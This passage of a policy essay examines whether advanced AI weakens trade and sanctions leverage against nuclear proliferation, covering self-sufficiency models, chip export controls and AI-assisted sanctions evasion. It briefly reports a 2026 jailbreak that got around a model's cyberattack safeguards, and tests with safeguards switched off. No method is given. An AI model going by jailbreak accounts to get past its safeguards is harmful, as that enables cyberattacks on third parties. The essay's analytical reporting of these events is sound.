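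Davidson also considers the objection that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson supposes that ending all trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and with fast growth it could soon make up the loss. Recovery would take almost 48 years if output doubled every 30 years, but only 19 months if it doubled every year.

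This answer is weak for a country that lacks something essential. The recovery takes 19 months only if the economy can keep doubling without the missing imports, which is the point in dispute. Even after recovering, the country would be poorer than if it had kept trading.

Davidson finds another objection more persuasive, that followers can copy technologies the leader worked hard to develop. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Without that effort, Davidson expects a lot of trade. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling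 their systems abroad, to German manufacturers for example.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines the same disagreement with a mathematical model for the research organization RAND. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly in both. The gap in income per person, measured in logarithms, is

Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

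where Δκ is the gap in capital, Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz is the gap in how widely the blocs use AI. Capital's share of income, α, is set at 0.3. These gaps can reinforce each other. Better AI finds more uses, wider use produces data that improves it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying by the follower and shortages of hardware work against the leader.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires its growth rate to be about 26 percentage points higher than the follower's. The share of runs that produced a gap this large ranged from 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

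In 1,942 of these 2,024 extreme outcomes, better AI sped up its own improvement. The strength of this feedback was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value. Roughly 78 percent of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. A reader who thinks runaway improvement is unlikely should therefore expect extreme dominance far less than half the time. Sytsma presents the runs as an exploration of possible outcomes, not a forecast.

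The model also can't show whether the leader would be self-sufficient. It has only one good, and the blocs trade only capital, so it can't represent a shortage of a particular material such as gallium. A real country 100 times as rich as its rivals might still need a material that only they supply, though it could spend enormous sums on finding a substitute.

### Trade during the AI boom

AI has increased trade so far, and economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) expect it to continue doing so. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) projects that by 2040 world trade could be 34 to 37 percent larger than it would be without AI, because AI would reduce the cost of trading, create new services to sell abroad, and raise productivity most in industries that already trade heavily. World output would be only 12 to 13 percent larger, according to Reuters'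 *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025), so the ratio of trade to output would be about a fifth higher. But the projection does not include robots that make imports unnecessary, so it is weak evidence about a world that has them.

Recent trade figures are more solid. *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026) reports that trade in chips, servers and other goods used for AI grew by 16 percent in 2024, 31 percent in 2025 and 67 percent in the first half of 2026. These goods accounted for 47 percent of the growth in world goods trade in that half-year. In October the WTO raised its forecast for goods trade growth in 2026 from 1.9 to 3.9 percent, despite the war in the Gulf. Its economists had expected the boom in AI goods to slow by now.

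A country that imports servers and robots may, however, be buying the means to import less later. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* makes this point about solar panels. Most countries depend heavily on China for them, but an installed panel produces electricity for 25 to 30 years. An oil embargo can hurt within weeks, whereas an embargo on solar panels would mainly stop a country from adding or replacing them. Chips are somewhere in between, since they last for several years but a country that can't buy new ones falls further behind each year.

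### What an AI economy still has to import

Paterson (2026), in *AI as a Trade Weapon in the Great Power Contest*, expects the United States and China to depend on trade for semiconductors and critical minerals for years to come. Chips use gallium and germanium, and the electricity grids that power them need copper, aluminum and nickel. China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths and has already restricted exports. South Korean companies are among the few that make the memory chips used in AI servers. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and it relies on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss.

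Of these chokepoints, rare earths would be easier to escape than lithography machines. Many countries have rare earth deposits, and China's lead in refining owes a lot to low costs and to its acceptance of pollution that other countries didn't want. Automated refineries could reduce that advantage. A lithography machine contains many thousands of precise parts, and much of the knowledge needed to make them is inside the companies that do so.

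AI also needs a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 recently. The 2030 figure is about as much electricity as Japan now uses in total. A country that generates this power from imported gas becomes more exposed to events like the closing of the Strait of Hormuz.

Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that AI will frustrate governments that want to depend less on others. They argue that middle powers may fall further behind the leading countries, which will still need resources and partners abroad. They see the challenge as managing dependence wisely rather than escaping it.

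This argument is convincing about today's AI industry, but less so about a future in which AI finds the substitutes. It is also about countries that want power and influence, whereas a government that only wants to survive sanctions doesn't have to keep up with the United States.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes how such a government, in a middle power, might settle for closing much of its market and making its own goods, inefficiently, at roughly the standard of 2026. Leicht considers this a trap because companies without the best AI would struggle to compete, so protection would spread from one industry to the next while the rest of the world became far richer. But the arrangement could be stable, and the country could still build nuclear weapons, which need only 1940s technology.

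But the faster other countries grow, the more a government gives up by choosing isolation. If a country's economy would grow 8 percent a year with foreign frontier AI and 3 percent without it, ten years without it would leave its income 38 percent lower than it could have been. By comparison, the open state in the earlier example loses 9.7 percent of its income under autarky.

### When the United States withdrew two models

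A government whose country produces frontier AI can cut off foreign users within hours. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

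The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found it. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

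On June 26 the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) presents the settlement as more like a truce than a victory for either side. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release and to develop common standards with other companies for judging jailbreaks. Foreign organizations still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated their access with the government.

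This episode doesn't show whether a threat to withdraw AI would change other governments' conduct, because the United States demanded nothing from them. The damage was also limited, since Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the episode showed that foreign users were sensitive to a cut-off, but not how vulnerable they would be to a long one. A threat against a single country would probably be easier to carry out, because companies can block a country without checking every user's nationality.

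Other governments noticed the risk. The French president warned that Europe could not build on models that might disappear overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares their position with that of countries that relied on GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, even though Europe was an American ally.

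Matching the best AI models would be harder than replacing GPS. A navigation system stays useful for many years, but a government that trained one excellent model would soon have to pay far more for the next. The cost of training the best models has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a training run would cost 32 to 525 times as much after five years.

### Which states could do without trade?

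Just Security suggests that only a handful of countries could attempt self-sufficiency in AI, and that even they may be unable to achieve it. Self-sufficiency across the wider economy is harder still. The table gives rough strengths and weaknesses for the two leading AI powers and three countries whose possible interest in nuclear weapons is often discussed.

| Country | Has nuclear weapons? | Main strengths | Main needs from abroad |
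|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Food, oil and gas, frontier AI | Refined rare earths, advanced chips, lithography machines |
| China | Yes | Manufacturing, robots, refined minerals, AI | Oil, advanced chips, lithography machines |
| South Korea | No | Memory chips, reactors, shipbuilding | Fuel, grain, frontier AI |
| Japan | No | Robots, chip materials, machine tools | Fuel, food, frontier AI |
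| Saudi Arabia | No | Oil, sunshine, money | Food, machinery, chips, frontier AI |

The United States and China have the best chance of becoming self-sufficient, because each has a huge home market, a large industrial base and its own leading AI developers. Russia and India might also become partly self-sufficient. All four already have nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan could automate their factories more easily than most countries but would still import nearly all their oil and gas. Saudi Arabia could power many robots but would have to import them.

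Countries that might build nuclear weapons could therefore become easier to pressure if they come to rely on foreign AI, because they would have more to lose.

The earlier deterrence rule shows how this could work. Suppose better domestic production halves the open state's loss from a trade cut-off, to 4.9 percent of its income. If the probability of sanctions is still 0.8, the expected loss falls to 3.9 percent. The government values the weapons at 6 percent of income, so it starts a program. But if sanctions also cut off its access to frontier AI, an additional loss of about 2.8 percent of income would be enough to deter it again.

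This assumes that the United States would be willing to act. In June 2026 it restricted an American company's models for security reasons, even though this did some harm to American customers. It would have more reason to hesitate to act against South Korea, because American AI companies need South Korean memory chips.

### Downloaded models and purchased robots

Open-weight models weaken this new leverage. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that no country can suddenly ban the use of these models. Chinese companies have led in releasing them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

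British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results suggest that a country switching to Kimi K3 would have a capable substitute, but they cover only hacking, so they can't show how much economic output the country would lose.

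How many chips a country needs depends on what it uses the model for. If each of Kimi K3's weights takes up half a byte, one copy needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which just fits on a machine with eight 192-gigabyte chips. A government could hide a few such machines and use them for a weapons program. Running an economy on the model would take far more chips, and foreign suppliers could refuse to sell them.

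The value of frontier access also depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones. If an economy is growing 8 percent a year, and losing access to the best AI delays all its growth by the length of that lag, a six-month delay would reduce its income by 3.8 percent. That would be enough to deter the open state in the last example, but the 1.9 percent loss from a three-month delay would not. This simple calculation probably understates the loss in areas such as cybersecurity, where Leicht argues that a model is only good enough if it can match an adversary's.

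Open models may not stay this close. Leicht sees signs that Chinese companies are moving away from publishing their best work, and Beijing could order them to stop. Other countries would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated. A country could instead pay for Chinese models run on Chinese servers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that the June restrictions will encourage this. Relying on those servers would let China cut the country off, and it would make a threat from Washington alone much less effective.

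In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree advertised a small humanoid robot for about $6,000. A robot like this is imported once and can keep working after an embargo begins. But it needs spare parts, and its motors contain rare-earth magnets that come mostly from China. The supplier might also be able to disable it through a software update. A country would be much safer from pressure if its robots could make more robots, including the motors and chips, from local materials, but no country can do that today.

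Other governments may therefore lose leverage over time. While a country is building data centers and buying its first large fleets of robots, an embargo could stop the whole effort. Once it has enough machines to maintain and replace them itself, the same embargo would do much less harm, so outsiders who suspected a nuclear weapons program would have a reason to act before then.

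## Could AI weaken sanctions and export controls even if trade continues?

A country can become harder to restrain without importing any less. AI might help it make equipment that exporters refuse to sell, or help it evade sanctions and hide a weapons program. A government that depends on automated production might also care less about the citizens whom sanctions hurt. The evidence is strongest for evasion, because North Korea already uses AI for it. The evidence is weaker that AI would help countries make equipment they can't buy, since many could build enrichment equipment without foreign help long before modern AI, and specialists expect AI to add only a little. The claim that automation would make governments care less about their citizens is mostly theoretical.

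### Can a weapons program do without foreign suppliers?

Supplier controls make each purchase slow and risky. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other when they refuse an export license, so a buyer who is turned down usually has to use middlemen, who charge more, deliver late and sometimes supply the wrong thing. Every order also gives intelligence agencies a chance to notice the program.

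R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist and former State Department adviser, thinks export controls can no longer stop a competent state. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or any goods that exporters could control. He draws on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Fourteen countries succeeded with "a minimum of technical and human resources," according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The hard part now is running a research program, which Libya failed to do and Iraq may have failed to do as well.

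Most of the countries that learned to make centrifuges never built a bomb. Kemp explains their restraint partly by their economic and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation. If that is right, withholding technology had already become much less effective before AI, which makes those ties more important. A fall in trade dependence would weaken one of the main remaining restraints.

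In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery uses some of Kemp's figures to reach a more reassuring conclusion. The paper examines A. Q. Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had based Pakistan's program on incomplete plans for a design that its European owners had already abandoned. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to get a working version, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. Khan's customers inherited these problems. Because the customers all used the same parts, American and British intelligence could follow the shipments, and in 2003 they intercepted a cargo bound for Libya.

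So foreign help slowed and exposed these programs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pakistan, since many of the countries that worked alone had stronger industries. Governments turn to foreign suppliers partly because they doubt their own engineers. Even if AI taught those engineers nothing new, it could make governments more confident in them. More governments might then develop weapons at home, where export controls have little to delay and intelligence agencies have fewer purchases to track.

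But enrichment is only part of a weapons program. In *Shopping For Mass Destruction*, Salisbury (2024) finds that North Korea, despite its successes, still relies on foreign technology for its nuclear and missile programs, and expects it to do so for a long time. Supplier controls have also lasted better when exporters cooperate. CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, judges that cooperative nuclear controls were weaker than some governments wanted but more stable and successful than the denial-based controls on conventional military technology (CISSM 2023).

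### What AI and 3-D printing add

*Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) is the most systematic study of AI's effect on weapons programs. Over a year, its researchers surveyed and interviewed specialists and held a workshop to assess the next five to ten years. They sum up AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility." AI can speed up research and help run factories, but it can't supply enriched uranium or plutonium or replace technicians' hands-on skill. The best data for training a specialized model is also scarce or secret.

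Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help most in states that already have strong scientists, who can check its answers and add their own data. South Korea and Japan have such scientists, but a lack of skill never kept them from building nuclear weapons. A state with weaker scientists would gain general knowledge but still struggle to use it. Equipment for biological weapons was always harder to deny, because laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicine and farming. AI could also help with early research on these weapons, though the specialists thought the need for practical skill remained a serious barrier.

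The specialists gave these views before the 2026 AI models existed. They named developments that would change their assessment, including robots that can do hands-on work and models that match human knowledge in every field. AI has improved a good deal since then, so their reassurance about expertise has weakened more than their point about nuclear material.

3-D printing could let a state make some parts that it would otherwise have to import. Montgomery doubts that it has helped proliferators much so far. Printers have trouble with large parts, and people still do much of the work before and after printing. Exporters already control some of the powders used in printing, so an order for them could alert other governments, just as an order for metal tubes once did. But Montgomery relies on a 2017 study to say there is no evidence of increased risk, and printers and their software have improved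 since then.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think Montgomery is too reassured by past cases. States struggled to absorb earlier nuclear technology because few of their people understood it. Companies everywhere use general-purpose AI, so a government will already have people who know how to work with it, much as Ukraine's hobby drone racers helped to start its military drone force. This argument is good on expertise but less convincing on the poor management that held back Libya, since AI can't make rival officials follow the project plans it draws up.

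### AI-assisted evasion

A weapons program that still needs foreign parts also needs foreign money and ways to spend it without attracting attention. The UN's former panel of experts documented hundreds of cases in which North Korea evaded sanctions to earn money or buy restricted goods. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, finds that North Korea and Iran are now using AI to evade sanctions. In what Arnold calls AI-assisted evasion, people run the scheme and use AI for separate tasks, such as forging a bank statement. In AI-enabled evasion, AI runs the whole scheme. Arnold expects a shift from the first to the second over the next three to five years.

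AI has not given evaders fundamentally new methods. They still need middlemen, shell companies and countries with lax controls. But AI can produce convincing documents and handle the paperwork for many companies at once, and Arnold fears that this could overwhelm enforcement agencies and banks that still do much of their checking by hand. The paper relies mainly on interviews and official reports, which are good evidence that evaders use AI, but not of how much more they earn with it.

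Recent cases fit this account. Google said in November 2026 that suspected North Korean hackers had used AI to deceive people at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe, and had spread malware through AI coding assistants (Reddy 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). In October the United States sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians over schemes to place North Korean IT workers in foreign jobs (Sokolin 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). The workers' wages help pay for North Korea's weapons programs.

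Much of this evasion would work without AI. Business Quarter's *Treasury identifies proliferation risks across UK finance* (2026) reports that a British government assessment lists false identities, complex company structures and cryptocurrency among the main dangers. The largest known North Korean theft took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the FBI's public notice about it did not mention AI. That was more than half the value of North Korea's trade with China that year. Stolen money is especially useful to a government under sanctions because no trading partner can threaten to withhold it.

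Fully autonomous evasion is not yet common. The technology analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in *Another IT governance headache* (2026) that fully autonomous evasion networks "sit on the horizon" and that the evidence is strongest for forged documents, fake identities and similar deceptions.

Banks and governments can use AI too, for instance to compare thousands of trade documents and flag contradictions that a clerk would miss. But a bank usually sees only its own customers, and privacy laws limit what it can share. An evader can try many banks and learn from each refusal. Arnold recommends a shared pool of transaction data with the names disguised, and expects an "AI arms race" between evaders and enforcers.

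Better software won't help where governments don't enforce the rules. RUSI's *Beware the Robots* reports that the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards found only 16 percent of the countries it assessed were effectively applying its recommendations on proliferation financing. Some of the largest sanctions breaches are also committed openly. Russia did not need forged papers to send North Korea a million barrels of refined oil. AI could forge a tanker's papers, but it could not get the tanker past the American blockade of Iran. AI-assisted evasion therefore probably matters more for money and small parts than for bulk goods.

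Even partial evasion can undo deterrence. In the earlier example, the open state expected sanctions to cost it 7.8 percent of its income and valued nuclear weapons at 6 percent of income. If evasion spared it a quarter of the loss, the expected cost would fall to 5.8 percent, and the state would start a weapons program even though it traded as much as before.

### Hiding a program and finding it

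Sanctions can deter a secret program only if other governments are likely to discover it. If they always impose sanctions after discovering a program, the open state would lose 9.7 percent of its income when caught, so it would start a program once the chance of discovery fell below about 62 percent. Secrecy wouldn't protect the state from sanctions forever, because a weapon can't frighten an enemy that doesn't know or suspect it exists. But once a state reveals a finished weapon, sanctions have to make it give the weapon up, which is much harder than deterring it from starting a program.

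Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that hide nuclear programs and technologies that reveal them. Their index is

advantage of the hider = P − D

where P is a state's ability to avoid detection and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. They start P at 20 and D at 50, because they think detection is now well ahead. P rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, as commercial AI improves quickly and then meets physical limits. D rises in jumps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis, as they did after discovering the extent of Iraq's secret program in 1991. When P and D are equal, the chance of detection is slightly better than even. It never falls below 10 percent.

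In the model, a state somewhere in the world starts a secret weapons effort once every 20 years on average. In a second version, attempts become more frequent as hiding gets easier, up to one every five years. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. "Large upgrades" means three big, early improvements in detection instead of two modest ones.

| AI progress | Ability to hide first doubles in | Modest upgrades | Large upgrades | Modest upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
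|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that large, early investments in detection could contain the risk if AI progresses slowly or moderately. They think that if AI progresses fast, governments would do better to limit the spread of dangerous AI and give states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

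These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Large upgrades barely help in the fast case because they raise D only to 82, far below the ceiling of 120 for P. D also rises by the same fixed steps however fast AI improves, although AI could improve detection too. The nearly perfect result in the slow case depends on stopping at ten years, since under the same equations hiding overtakes the upgraded detectors about four months later.

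One of the paper's policy claims also conflicts with its equations. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fast cases. In their published formula, the number of undetected attempts is proportional to one minus that minimum, so the change would reduce the risk by only about 6 percent. They offer the model as a way to think about the race, not as a forecast. It helps show why delay matters, but its numbers are not evidence that AI will favor hiders.

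AI already helps find nuclear activity. The organization that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and analysts use AI to search satellite images and trade records for anything unusual. The results are uneven. Montgomery cites one attempt that used news articles to look for weapons programs and missed some known cases. A government that knows what satellites can detect may also learn to hide what it builds from them.

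Technology also can't replace access or informants. The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium because inspectors could not get in, and better image analysis would not fix that. The United States learned what it needed about Taiwan's program from a scientist inside it. If AI replaced some of a program's scientists, fewer people would know enough to inform on it, although the computers running the AI would give foreign hackers another way in.

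### Would an automated government need its people?

Sanctions often work by hurting people whose support a government needs, such as army officers, the exporters in Solingen's account or the Iranian voters who elected Hassan Rouhani. A government that depended on fewer people might face less of this pressure.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A ruler who lives on oil money doesn't have to tax a productive population, so he has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Drago and Laine think AI that can replace workers could weaken the same incentives elsewhere. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population, so its elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho treats this as an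 unlikely but extreme outcome. In such a country, sanctions that put people out of work would do little to pressure the government.

Oil states offer a partial test, but researchers disagree even about whether oil makes rulers less accountable. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth made countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect.

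Oil money gives poor protection from sanctions because most of it comes from foreign buyers, as Iran found in 2012. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2010 that sanctions destabilized dictatorships built around one person, which tend to depend on outside income such as aid and taxes on trade. They found that sanctions had little effect on the survival of rulers backed by a party or the army. A government's source of income therefore seems to matter, and income from abroad leaves it more vulnerable to sanctions.

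Oil states show that losing money doesn't always make a ruler give in. Saddam Hussein stayed in power through the ruinous sanctions on Iraq after 1990. His government handed out food rations, which made hungry people depend on him more. But Iraq was also a brutal police state, so its oil wealth alone can't explain his survival.

An automated economy that made goods for its own people could give a government more freedom than oil does, because it would need neither a large workforce nor foreign buyers. But until the country could make its own chips and run its own models, it would depend on foreign suppliers, much as an oil state depends on foreign buyers. Carvalho expects leading AI companies to become able to deny a whole country access to systems it relies on, which he compares to calling a national strike.

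Even a highly automated government would need some people to maintain its machines and command its forces. Other countries could freeze those people's foreign assets and stop them from traveling. But a ruler with only a few thousand people to satisfy could probably afford to compensate them. The CNAS survey also found that narrowly targeted sanctions succeed less often than broad ones.

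## Do export controls on AI chips restrain China or speed its self-sufficiency?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips that train and run the most capable AI models. This policy of denial targets a country large enough to try to replace everything it loses. China's response can show how fast a determined government finds substitutes, and whether a cut-off makes it try harder. It can't show whether denial stops a state from seeking nuclear weapons, because China already has them.

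### Where the chokepoints are

A few companies dominate each stage of AI chip production. Engineers design the chip with specialized software. A lithography machine then uses light to print the circuits onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, and the factory cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

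| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD, using software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Strong designers, including Huawei and Cambricon |
| Lithography | ASML | Older ASML machines, none of the most advanced |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC, about two generations behind |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Little HBM of its own |

The United States makes only some of these products, but nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software. Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with that technology. It can therefore stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer, much as its control over dollar payments lets it interfere in trade between Iran and a third country.

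### From October 2022 to the rule on overseas data centers

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. A chip needed a license only if it exceeded limits on both its computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon offered China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The Commerce Department stopped those sales a year later. It also extended its licensing rules for chipmaking equipment, which had applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, added controls on high-bandwidth memory with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*.

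In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have used the resulting gap to buy Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips without a license. A year after that announcement, BIS (2026) issued guidance stating that any company with a Chinese parent had needed a license all along.

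US policy on direct sales to China also shifted. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and in July it said it would allow sales again. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules further by ending the presumption that officials would refuse licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. Officials would now review each application. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and check who would use them, including remotely.

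The rule of November 19, 2026 tightened controls again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries to get computing power without importing the chips. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions on shipments. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

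Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. It applies to linked data centers as a group, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a cluster across several buildings.

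A cluster of that size is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips, and a model that needed 50 times as much computing would take 21 years. The rule therefore still allows small models and ordinary business use, but makes it very hard to train a frontier model abroad without a license.

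Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for buyers with American headquarters. The rule is not aimed at these countries, but their AI plans now depend partly on decisions in Washington. It removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

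Congress may restrict chip sales to China further. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes growing support for new limits after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). None of the three had become law by December 5.

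- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

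### How many chips can China make?

Chinese production has grown quickly from a low base, but the totals include a lot of foreign silicon. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, The Decoder reported. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, which it obtained despite the controls. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so even if every chip in both years were a 910C, they would need only about 2.6 million dies, fewer than Huawei had in stock.

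The stockpile was due to run out within months, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was preparing to take over. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei planned to roughly double its output in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Its smaller rival Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips.

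The main limit on China's AI chip production is now high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies can't yet make enough of. Tom's Hardware found that Huawei's 910C chip still used memory stacks from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, including chips that use stockpiled memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese memory production grows toward 2030, and the technology writer Luke James reported that Huawei has announced chips with its own high-bandwidth memory.

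These percentages exaggerate the gap between the two countries because they compare Huawei with Nvidia, which sells to the whole world. They also depend on estimates of what Huawei hides. Still, the error would have to be enormous for China to be close to supplying itself.

The quality of China's AI chips is improving more slowly than the quantity. SMIC makes Huawei's 910 series with 7-nanometer technology, while TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips with 4-nanometer technology. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system combines 384 of them and has about 1.7 times the computing power of a 72-chip Nvidia rack, but uses about four times as much electricity. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries because it has been adding power stations quickly.

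Lithography is the reason SMIC has fallen behind. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China, so SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. This takes longer and ruins more chips. Chinese factories bought large numbers of these older machines while they could, and China provided 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024. ASML expects that share to be about 20 percent in 2026. Like the solar panels and robots discussed earlier, a machine already in China keeps working for years as long as someone can maintain it, which is why the MATCH Act covers servicing.

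### Smuggling and renting

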